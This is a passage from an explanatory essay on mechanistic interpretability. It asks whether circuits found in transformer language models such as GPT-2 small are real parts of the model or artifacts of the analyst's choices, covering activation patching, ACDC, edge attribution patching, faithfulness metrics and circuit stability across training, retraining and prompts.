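# Are circuits in large models well-defined objects or artifacts of the chosen decomposition?

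## What a circuit is and how one is found

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining its parts. Many of them look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for one behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. Papers often use phrases like "the induction circuit", which suggest that each behaviour has its own distinct circuit, but researchers disagree about whether that is right. Analysts identify circuits indirectly. They divide the model into parts, choose test sentences and a scoring rule, and run a search that returns a list of parts. The list can change if they divide the model differently or use a different search.

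### The model as a graph

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. In each layer, attention heads move information from one token's position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so the vector becomes a running total of the components' contributions. Researchers call this total the residual stream, and Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a communication channel that all the components share.

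Because the stream is a sum, the input to any component is the sum of the outputs of everything before it, and analysts can study each term on its own. This lets them draw the model as a graph in which every head and every MLP block is a node. An edge runs from one node to another when the second takes the first one's output as part of its input. Edges can skip layers, so a head in the bottom layer has a direct edge to a head in the top one.

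Most experiments in this field use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. With 117 million parameters, it is tiny by present standards. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, so *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) takes 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks as candidate parts. The number of edges is usually given as 32,491, for instance in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains this count. A head has three separate inputs, so every connection into a head counts as three edges. Two of these inputs, the query and the key, together determine where the head attends, and the third, the value, determines what it copies. The total consists of 28,512 edges between heads, 3,744 between a head and either an MLP block or the model's input, 78 among the MLP blocks and the input, and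 157 into the output.

This is only one way to build the graph. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every node a separate copy at each token position, so GPT-2 small's graph has about 593,000 edges on a typical test sentence, even though the model's weights and computation are the same. Other graphs are finer still, and use as nodes single neurons or features that a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, has learned to extract. The decomposition is the choice of what counts as a node, and the analyst makes it before any search begins.

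### The indirect object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the field's most popular test case. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, so the natural measure of success is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3 percent of 100,000 such sentences, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

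A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues reported a circuit of 26 attention heads that, on their account, does this. Some heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first and detect the repetition. Others carry that signal to the end of the sentence and reduce later heads' attention to "John". The last group, the name movers, copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues did not search the MLP blocks, so their claim covers only the heads.

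### One patching step

To find out whether a head matters, one can disturb it and see what happens to the answer. The standard way of doing so is activation patching, and for a single head it goes like this:

1. The analyst runs the model on the clean prompt and notes the logit difference.
2. The analyst runs the model on a corrupted input, a changed prompt that lacks the cue for the behaviour, and saves the activations. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", after which "Mary" and "John" are about equally likely.
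3. The analyst runs the clean prompt again, but overwrites the output of the chosen head with its saved value from the corrupted run. Everything downstream of the head recomputes as usual.
4. The analyst compares the logit differences. If the clean run gave 3.5 and the patched run gives 2.3 (made-up numbers), the swap cost 1.2.

Then the analyst averages over many pairs of prompts. To test an edge instead of a node, the analyst overwrites the head's output only where it enters one later component. Wang and colleagues used a related technique, which they call path patching, to look for heads with a direct effect on the output. Patching three heads in the later layers greatly reduced the logit difference. Patching two others raised it, so in the unpatched model those two heads reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

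The swap can also go the other way, from the clean run into the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") tests whether a part is necessary to keep the behaviour, while putting clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Suppose a component C responds only when both A and B are active. Noising A breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough for C, noising A alone does nothing and denoising A restores the behaviour. An analyst who patches in only one direction will therefore miss parts of one of these structures.

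The corrupted input matters as much as the direction, because patching can only detect parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt changes the names but keeps the grammar, the experiment locates where the model represents the names. If it changes them so that no name occurs twice, the experiment also finds the parts that detect repetition. Neither version detects the components that handle English grammar or predict that a name comes next, though the model surely needs those too.

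Patching is one form of ablation, the general practice of replacing a part's activation to see what the part contributes. Analysts have several replacement values to choose from:

| Replacement value | Effect on the part's signal |
|---|---|
| Zero | Removes everything, including any constant level on which later parts depend |
| Mean over a set of prompts | Removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant |
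| The part's value on another, randomly drawn prompt | Stays within the part's normal range but may clash with the rest of the sentence |
| The part's value on the corrupted input | Changes only what differs between the paired prompts; requires well-matched pairs |
| The constant that does the least damage | Removes all information about the prompt; the analyst has to find the constant by training |

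Wang and colleagues used means, which still required choosing which sentences to average over. A mean over indirect-object sentences would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, because every such sentence repeats a name. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

Li and Janson proposed using the constant in the last row, a method they call optimal ablation. They argue that replacing an activation does harm by deleting information, and may also do harm by feeding later parts a misleading or incoherent value. Only the harm from deletion is evidence of what the part was for. For the median component on the indirect object task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the loss under zero ablation and 33 percent of the loss under mean ablation. Zero and mean ablation also remove all information about the prompt, so most of the loss they cause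 must come from the misleading or incoherent replacement value.

### From single tests to a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes the usual workflow. Researchers pick a behaviour, a dataset, a metric and a decomposition, then patch repeatedly to remove whatever does not matter. They often repeat the whole process with slightly different prompts or nodes "until they are satisfied with the explanation". Conmy and colleagues automated the removal step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

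ACDC starts from the complete graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the edge's activation with the corrupted value, and measures how far the output has moved from that of the full model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions coincide and grows as they separate. Write G for the full graph, H for what is left of it, and D for the divergence. ACDC deletes an edge if

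D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ

and keeps it otherwise. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had already found all 68.

The analyst chooses ACDC's threshold τ, which the algorithm does not determine. A lower τ gives a larger circuit. In the indirect object task, Conmy and colleagues recovered the heads that make the right answer less likely only with very small thresholds. The analyst also chooses the order of the tests. Each test starts from what the earlier ones left in place, and in one of their experiments the order in which ACDC visited a node's inputs affected the result.

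ACDC is slow, because every test of an edge needs another run of the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the tests with an estimate. If an activation moves from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric should change by about the size of the move times the slope of the metric:

score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient of the metric at the clean activation

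Activations are vectors, so the product is a dot product. Two forward runs and one backward run, the same backward pass used in training, supply these numbers for all the edges at once. The analyst then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k. This method is called edge attribution patching (EAP). The analyst chooses k instead of τ and has fewer metrics to choose from than with ACDC. KL divergence is unsuitable because it is at its minimum in the clean run, where its slope is zero, so every edge would score zero.

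The estimate is rough. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP's scores and the effects of real patching (R² = 0.27). Yet overall, EAP matched the circuits found by hand better than ACDC did, which they call surprising. This result may reflect flaws in the hand-found circuits, which they admit are imperfect, as much as differences between the two methods.

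EAP can give an important edge a score near zero if the loss is flat at the clean activation but steep a little further away. Hanna and colleagues addressed this error with a variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the slope over several blends of the corrupted and clean prompts. Five points were enough in practice. Suppose an activation falls from 2 to 0 under corruption, and the slope of the loss at five points from the corrupted prompt to the clean one is −0.9, −0.6, −0.3, −0.1 and 0. EAP uses only the last slope and returns 0. EAP-IG uses the mean, −0.38, and returns −2 × −0.38 = 0.76, a sizeable estimated increase in loss.

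To turn scores into a circuit, Hanna and colleagues added edges greedily up to a fixed number and removed nodes left with no inputs or no outputs. They aimed to keep 1 to 2 percent of the model's edges and at least 85 percent of its performance. These targets are conventions, as is the choice to use absolute scores, which keeps edges that work against the right answer. An analyst who wants the best-performing small circuit would drop those edges.

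*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) breaks the ablation alone into six choices: the decomposition; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; the replacement value; the token positions; the direction of the swap; and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. No two of the seven well-known studies it compares made the same six choices.

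### What makes a circuit good

Researchers most often report a circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output on the task. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure the performance that remains. Wang and colleagues' circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, so it kept 87 percent of the performance.

There is no agreed formula, though. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, call circuit metrics "largely not standardized". They subtract the score of the empty circuit, in which the analyst has ablated every part:

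faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

If a full model scores 3.5, an empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit being tested 2.9, the formula gives 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.80, while the plain ratio gives 2.9 / 3.5 = 0.83. That difference is harmless, but it is a bigger problem that under some definitions a lower score is better. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), the faithfulness score is the average gap between model and circuit. Wang and colleagues likewise report 0.1 for a circuit that does well, which would be close to total failure on the benchmark's scale. Mueller and colleagues also score each search method over a range of circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the graph to all of it, so that the comparison doesn't depend on a lucky choice of threshold.

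A faithful circuit is sufficient, meaning it can produce the behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated. It is necessary if ablating it, while leaving the rest of the model running, breaks the behaviour. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model that has two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can produce the answer. Each circuit is therefore sufficient but not necessary. They found something similar in GPT-2 small. When they ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying.

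They therefore added a completeness test, in which the analyst removes the same heads from the circuit and the model and checks whether the two still behave alike. Their circuit passed when the heads were chosen at random. But a search for the most damaging removals found sets of heads that left the logit differences of the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, which is 87 percent of the original logit difference.

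A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. Wang and colleagues tested each of the 26 heads in their circuit and found that, once suitable other heads had been removed, removing that head changed the score by at least 1 percent of its original value. Researchers disagree on whether a circuit must be minimal. Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the minimal faithful subgraph, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda note that people in the field typically don't claim to have found the smallest one.

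All these criteria apply to one circuit at a time. Researchers usually compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that occur in either. If one circuit has edges a, b, c and d and another has c, d, e and f, they share two edges out of six, so the index is 2/6, or 0.33. This is a fairly strict measure, since each circuit contains half of the other's edges. The index can also be calculated for nodes. Li and Subramani ran two search methods on the same tasks and got an average node overlap of 0.23, which is what two circuits of equal size would have if they shared about 37 percent of their nodes.

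### Three questions and four views

Whether circuits are well-defined objects is really three questions, and evidence on one of them often passes for evidence on another.

Does a circuit do causal work? Ablation can answer this, at least for the prompts and replacement values that the analyst tried.

Ablating a circuit cannot settle whether it is the only one that produces the behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a change in behaviour after an ablation shows that the ablation had an effect, but not that the behaviour has a unique location. An explanation is identifiable if, given unlimited data, it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. If several explanations meet them, the evidence can only narrow the answer to that group, which statisticians call an equivalence class. In the toy model with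 two parallel circuits, no amount of extra data would make one of them the only sufficient circuit.

A circuit is stable if it stays the same when the method changes. Stability is separate from uniqueness. An algorithm that always visits edges in the same order could return the same one of twenty equally good circuits every time. A model might also contain exactly one good circuit that a noisy search keeps missing.

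Researchers' answers fall roughly into four views. The most straightforward is that circuits are real parts of the model, and a careful enough search will uncover them. A more sceptical view is that a reported circuit and its score reflect the analyst's settings as well as the model; Miller and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this. Others hold that a circuit exists only at a chosen level of detail, so it makes no sense to ask for the circuit behind a behaviour until someone has chosen the nodes. Li and Subramani's comparison of heads and MLP blocks with single neurons bears on this. The fourth view, from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), is that many different circuits fit the same behaviour equally well, and a search draws one of them.

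## The view that circuits are real parts of the model

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues gave the classic statement of this view in *Zoom In* (2020), after thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mainly in the image classifier InceptionV1. They claimed that networks consist of features, which are directions in a layer's activations (often single neurons) that respond to something recognisable, such as a curve. They also claimed that the weights between features form circuits that people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. They called this last claim universality.

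One of their circuits detects curves. Each curve detector has strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, arranged along the curve, and negative weights from detectors for the opposite orientation. Olah and colleagues set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, following their account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the trained circuit. It would be odd for that to work if their account didn't describe something in the network itself.

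Their evidence for universality was thinner, and they called it "anecdotal". They had found curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four image networks with different architectures. They argued that if universality holds widely, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features, and that if it mostly fails, researchers would have to study a few important models one by one. Circuits research could continue even then, so a circuit can be a real part of one model without occurring in any other.

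In this literature, researchers who call a circuit real are usually making three testable claims: the circuit recurs in other models or tasks, ablating it damages the behaviour, and anyone who understands it can predict the results of new experiments. Recurrence is the weakest evidence, because a flawed method could produce the same artifact in every model. Successful prediction is the strongest, because there is no particular reason for an account that merely fits the old data to fit new data.

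### Induction heads

The induction head is the best evidence for recurrence in language models. If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A then occurs again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. A second head, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token to the position after it. The induction head can then use this information to attend to the position after the earlier A and copy the token there.

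Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 transformers over the course of training. They tested each head on repeated sequences of random tokens, and counted it as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and made that following token more likely. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. During the same period, the models got much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there. At that level, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average.

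Two things happening at once may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. A one-layer model can't form an induction head, because the keys that help determine where its heads attend contain no information about the preceding token. The new design mixed that information in:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. If induction heads cause the improvement, one-layer models should now show it too, and deeper models might show it sooner. Both happened. In small models without MLP blocks, ablating the induction heads also removed almost all of the models' ability to learn from context.

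Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their full-scale models, and they acknowledge that their evidence for large models is only correlational. Models may learn at this point to combine layers in general, with induction heads being just one result. The one-layer experiment counts against that explanation for small models, since a one-layer model has no other layer to combine with.

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do, so finding them in dozens of models shows that the function recurs, but not that the wiring is the same in detail.

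### Predictions from the indirect object circuit

The indirect object circuit also led to successful predictions. Wang and colleagues suspected that the heads that detect the repeated "John" pass on where the name first occurred, not which name it was. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences where the name first occurred in a different position, the logit difference fell at least 88 percent as much as when they patched the heads that receive the signal. Outputs from sentences with other names in the same positions had less than 8 percent of the effect.

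If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the errors. The success is modest, since Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit, and that some heads behaved on them in ways their analysis did not cover.

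Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, went further, using a larger model and a second task. They first found the indirect object circuit again in GPT-2 medium, with the same types of head. One notable difference is that GPT-2 small has heads that lower the probability of the correct name, while the corresponding head in GPT-2 medium lowers the probability of the wrong name and is the most important head of all.

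The second task lists three objects, for instance a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time. Its circuit for this task also detects a repeated word, here "pencil", and ends with heads that copy a word to the output. In the middle step, it has heads that steer the copying heads towards the right word, whereas the indirect object circuit has heads that steer them away from the wrong one. Keeping the top 2 percent of heads in each round of patching gave two circuits that shared 25 heads. Four heads occurred only in the indirect object circuit and three only in the colour circuit, so the Jaccard index for heads is 25/32, or 0.78.

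That 78 percent overlap is high compared with other tasks. The indirect object circuit contained only 3 of the 18 components that GPT-2 medium used to complete a span of years, and only 4 of the 16 it used to name capital cities. But Merullo and colleagues picked the colour task because it seemed to need a strategy similar to the indirect object task's, so one should not expect as much overlap between two arbitrary tasks.

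Merullo and colleagues got their most persuasive result by correcting the model's attention in the colour task. Three heads that steer attention away from wrong names in the indirect object task were active in the colour task but spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads, and the head that lowers a word's probability, to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent with no new mistakes. The downstream effects are better evidence than the rise in accuracy, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend. As expected from the indirect object circuit, the copying heads, which the researchers had not altered, attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

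Results from larger models complicate this. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the output for the indirect object task and for the colours task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the ten heads on the indirect object list for GPT-2 XL had the same function on both tasks.

### Heads that change while the algorithm stays

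Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through training in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved 154 snapshots of each model over 300 billion tokens. In models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they ran EAP-IG on four tasks and kept the smallest circuit that preserved 80 percent of performance. Similar types of head appeared at similar points in training regardless of model size. Name movers, for example, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

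Individual heads changed function during training, however, while performance stayed steady. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for producing the next item in a sequence (such as "Friday" after "Thursday") lost that function as another head, six layers higher, gained it.

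Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had changed too. They split the indirect object algorithm into three steps, each a connection from one type of head to the next or to the output. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the relevant heads by the effect of ablating everything that could have influenced the same target. If the model had switched to another method, these ratios should have fallen sharply. They were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that write the answer, with no sudden shifts when heads changed roles.

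These figures leave room for disagreement. A ratio of 50 percent means that half of the effect comes from elsewhere, and changes in that half could go unnoticed. Tigges and colleagues ran this test on only one task, in one model family, and warn that harder tasks may allow more algorithms. They also counted the algorithm as the same across model sizes, even though the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head, present in the larger models, that detects repeated names.

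Tigges and colleagues also compared the lists of nodes in each circuit across training snapshots. The Jaccard index between snapshots was higher and steadier in larger models, though the circuit for predicting "he" or "she" changed considerably even late in training. Some of that change may come from the search, because a single extraction per snapshot is not enough to distinguish a change in the model from noise in the method. This doubt does not apply to the heads that swapped roles, because they measured those heads' behaviour directly.

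### Retraining the same model

A stricter test of universality is to train the same architecture again on the same data from a different random start, so that any differences must come from chance. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared nine such versions of each of four Pythia models, looking for heads that attend to the previous token. These heads emerged at nearly the same time in all of them, after about 2 billion tokens, and the growth curves for pairs of versions of the same model had an average correlation of 0.99. Their location was less predictable. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some versions and in layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

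Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested all heads rather than one type. They trained 26 architectures, most of them 50 times and GPT-2 small 5 times. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so they compared each head with every head in the same layer of another training run and kept the best match. They scored each match by the cosine similarity of the two attention patterns, which is 1 if the patterns are proportional. A head's stability is its average best-match score over all the other runs.

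In an eight-layer model, stability was about 1.0 in the first layer but fell to about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. In the deeper layers, unstable heads also tended to matter more to the model's output than the stable heads beside them, which counts against the idea that the important parts are the universal ones. The high scores at either end of the network may overstate stability there, because heads in those layers resemble their neighbours more than middle heads do, which makes a good match easier to find.

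Weight decay, a standard training setting that keeps weights small, made heads considerably more stable. So how consistently circuits recur depends partly on training settings. Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was much more stable than the heads that write to it, which suggests that retrained models may compute similar information in different ways.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a paper on models up to Pythia-70m, offers one account of how that could happen. The coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, so two models can store the same features along different directions. The paper therefore proposes that features and circuits are universal only up to a rotation, meaning that one model's directions match the other's once researchers apply the right rotation. On this account, findings about activations should transfer between models better than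 findings from ablating components, the method researchers usually use to find circuits. *What, Where, and How* (2026), on models that write code, similarly argues that universality should not be treated as one yes-or-no question, because the answer differs for its different parts.

### Consistency across inputs

A circuit that is a real part of one model should also do the same job on different examples of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that this often fails. The researchers ran EAP-IG separately on variants of the same task, and a circuit from one variant frequently performed badly on another. For some variants of the indirect object task, in all three models they tried, neither circuit worked on the other's sentences. They conclude that one task can involve several mechanisms. (Changing only how common the words are had no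 such effect on a copying task, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues.)

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats this kind of inconsistency as information about the model. A model that has really learned to add should use the same procedure for short and long numbers. To measure this, Sun does without a threshold and gives every edge e a score:

c(e) = average of (metric with e ablated − metric of the full model)

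Sun calls the full set of scores a soft circuit. Sun then splits the task into subtasks, ranks the edges by score in each one, and compares the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose four edges rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one subtask and 2, 1, 3, 4 on another. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. A model is circuit-stable at level ε if the average correlation between pairs of subtasks exceeds ε for every split of the task that the analyst considers.

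Sun applied this to addition in Google's Gemma-2-2b, with 64 subtasks for numbers of one to eight digits. Linking subtasks whose soft circuits correlated at 0.6 or more gave about five families. Sums with a longer first number fell into a different family from sums with a longer second number, though the order doesn't affect the answer. The model's accuracy split the same way, sometimes changing by more than 20 percentage points when the two lengths were swapped.

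In a second experiment, Microsoft's phi-1.5 evaluated logical expressions. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value doesn't change the answer, but the model used different soft circuits with and without them, and its accuracy fell by 40 percent when Sun added them. When the expression contains "and", brackets can change the answer, so a competent model should treat the bracketed and unbracketed versions differently. Phi-1.5 did so, and its accuracy held up. In a third experiment, prompting two larger models to reason step by step about sports questions raised both their accuracy and their circuit stability.

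This is useful evidence for the realist. If soft circuits reflected only the extraction method, there would be no obvious reason for their consistency to track how well a model generalises. But the link is a correlation over a handful of tasks, and it may have a simpler explanation. The scores measure changes in performance, so a subtask could yield a different ranking just because the model often fails on it. Sun also needs to know in advance whether a good model should use one procedure or two, since that determines whether high stability is a good or bad sign. The count of five families also depends on the cut-off, with one family at 0.4 and 64 close to 1.

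### Is the algorithm the real object?

These studies most reliably find the same function, such as copying a name, or the same order of steps, while the particular heads change during training, between retrained copies and between tasks in large models. This is slightly different from showing that circuits are real. A sceptic can say that the algorithm is the real object and that a circuit only records where the algorithm was in the model when it was studied. Most of the recurrence evidence also concerns whole heads, often from one extraction per task, so it is weak evidence on whether repeating an extraction would give exactly the same list of edges.

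The realist can answer that things often survive the replacement of their parts. A heart is still real when its cells change, and a fish's heart is still a heart though its layout differs from a mammal's. Trott makes a similar comparison with evolution, where different systems often perform the same computation in different ways, and concludes that two circuits probably need only share a function, strictly speaking, to count as the same. On this view, "the indirect object circuit" names a type of mechanism, and the 26 heads in GPT-2 small are one instance of it. The location still matters, because an algorithm does nothing until some set of weights carries it out. Merullo and colleagues could repair the model's performance on the colour task only because they knew which four heads to change.

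Identifying a circuit with its algorithm is a reasonable answer, but it gives up the idea that a circuit is a fixed set of components, which is what search algorithms return and what the Jaccard index compares. It also makes universality easier to establish. Any model that predicts text well has to copy names somehow, so finding a name-copying function in every model is not much of a discovery. Finding the same intermediate steps is more informative, but whether two circuits share them depends on how loosely the steps are described. The indirect object and colour circuits run the same algorithm if it is described as "detect a repetition, use it to guide attention, copy a word", but different ones if the description specifies whether the middle step points towards the right word or away from the wrong one. Sun's measure avoids this problem by comparing edges instead of algorithms, so two different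 sets of edges count as different even if they carry out the same procedure. Sun defends this by arguing that a model with duplicate mechanisms is more complex than it needs to be and should generalise worse. A realist who identifies the circuit with its algorithm can't use this solution, and needs a rule for how much two procedures can differ and still count as the same.

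## The view that circuits reflect the analyst's settings

A realist who identifies a circuit with its algorithm can accept that different models implement it with different heads. It is harder to explain why a circuit should change when only the analyst's settings change. Sceptics argue that this happens so often that a published circuit and its score reflect the method as much as the model.

### One circuit, many scores

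Miller and colleagues made an early and detailed case for this view. They remeasured the faithfulness of other researchers' published circuits, changing one detail of the ablation at a time. Wang and colleagues had obtained a score of 87 percent for the indirect object circuit by ablating whole heads with means and distinguishing between token positions. The score rose substantially when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of heads. It fell when they used values from corrupted prompts instead of means, though the difference was not statistically significant for edges. It also fell when they ablated at every token position instead of only at the positions the circuit specifies.

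Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below zero, meaning that the circuit favored the wrong name, to above 100 percent, meaning that it favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Ablating edges at specific positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about their circuit, and it gave a median score well over 100 percent. This suggests that the circuit leaves out parts of the model that weaken its tendency to favor the right name, so the high score isn't a sign of an especially good circuit.

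The circuit's score even depended on whether the analyst averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25 / 2.5, or 90 percent. Dividing first gives 75 and 150 percent, which average 112.5 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first. Scores for single prompts also varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. So the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

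Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct replacement value to use in an ablation, because the replacement value is part of what defines the task. They do think other choices about ablation can be correct. For instance, if a circuit is a set of edges, analysts should test it by ablating edges.

Miller and colleagues' clearest example is a tiny transformer whose makers compiled a short program into its weights instead of training it, so they know exactly what it computes. It calculates the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One attention head receives an edge directly from the input and uses only each token's position from it. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with its value on another prompt changes nothing, and by that test the edge is not part of the circuit. Replacing the value with zeros removes the position, so by that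 test the edge is part of the circuit. Conmy and colleagues had included the edge in the circuit that search algorithms were meant to find, but the algorithms they tested used values from other prompts, and so seemed to fail. Miller and colleagues changed the target circuit to match that replacement method and adapted two of the three algorithms to work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

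This result supports the realist as well as the sceptic. The prompts alone do not determine a circuit, but once the analyst chooses an ablation method, this model has a definite circuit and different algorithms agree on it. Similarly, in the indirect object task, zero ablation would include the parts that make the model predict a name next, while mean ablation would preserve that information and so leave those parts out. Two circuits that differ for this reason are answers to different questions, so they do not contradict each other.

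Results for trained models are less clear-cut. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran EAP-IG on two tasks in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. All twelve circuits scored at least 0.91 when the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with corrupted values, but scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00 when they used zeros. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the choice of ablation also changed how the search methods ranked. Contextual decomposition, which traces relevant signal through the model without using gradients, scored 0.89 with corrupted values, behind three variants of edge attribution patching that scored 1.00. With zeros, it scored 1.00 and the three variants scored between 0.22 and 0.88.

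Ablating edges with mean values can be just as disruptive. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that after the ablated edges were switched from corrupted values to means, circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. The effect seemed to grow with the number of ablated edges, so the smallest circuits would be the most fragile because they require ablating the most edges.

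Li and Subramani's main findings held when they repeated their experiments with mean ablation instead of zero ablation, but their results are more sensitive to a threshold. They found a circuit for each prompt and defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appear in at least a chosen share of the prompt circuits. With attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, the task circuit covered on average 60.8 percent of a single prompt's circuit when nodes had to appear in at least 85 percent of the prompt circuits, and 38.5 percent when they had to appear in all of them.

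### Circuit discovery as an estimate

An analyst who has fixed the ablation, the metric and the threshold still has to choose some prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this as an ordinary statistical problem. For one pair of prompts, the effect of an edge e has an exact value:

S(e, x, x′) = (metric on x with e set to its value on x′) − (metric on x)

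Here x is the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one. But a circuit is supposed to explain a behaviour in general, so the quantity an analyst really wants is the average over all the pairs of prompts that could count as examples of the task:

μ(e) = average of S(e, x, x′) over all such pairs

Analysts can't run the model on every input, so they average over a sample and then apply a rule, such as keeping the edges with the highest averages. On this view, a circuit is an estimate, like a poll result, and should come with a margin of error.

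Méloux and colleagues first measured how much the exact effects vary across prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. EAP's approximate scores varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over more prompts reduces the error in an edge's estimated effect, even when the effect varies widely between prompts. The remaining error matters most for edges near the threshold. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.100 and 0.098, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts, and the threshold falls between them. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.05 / √100 = 0.005, more than twice the difference between the edges. If the errors are independent, the two edges will appear in the wrong order in about 39 percent of samples. A circuit with many edges this close to the threshold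 will change with every sample.

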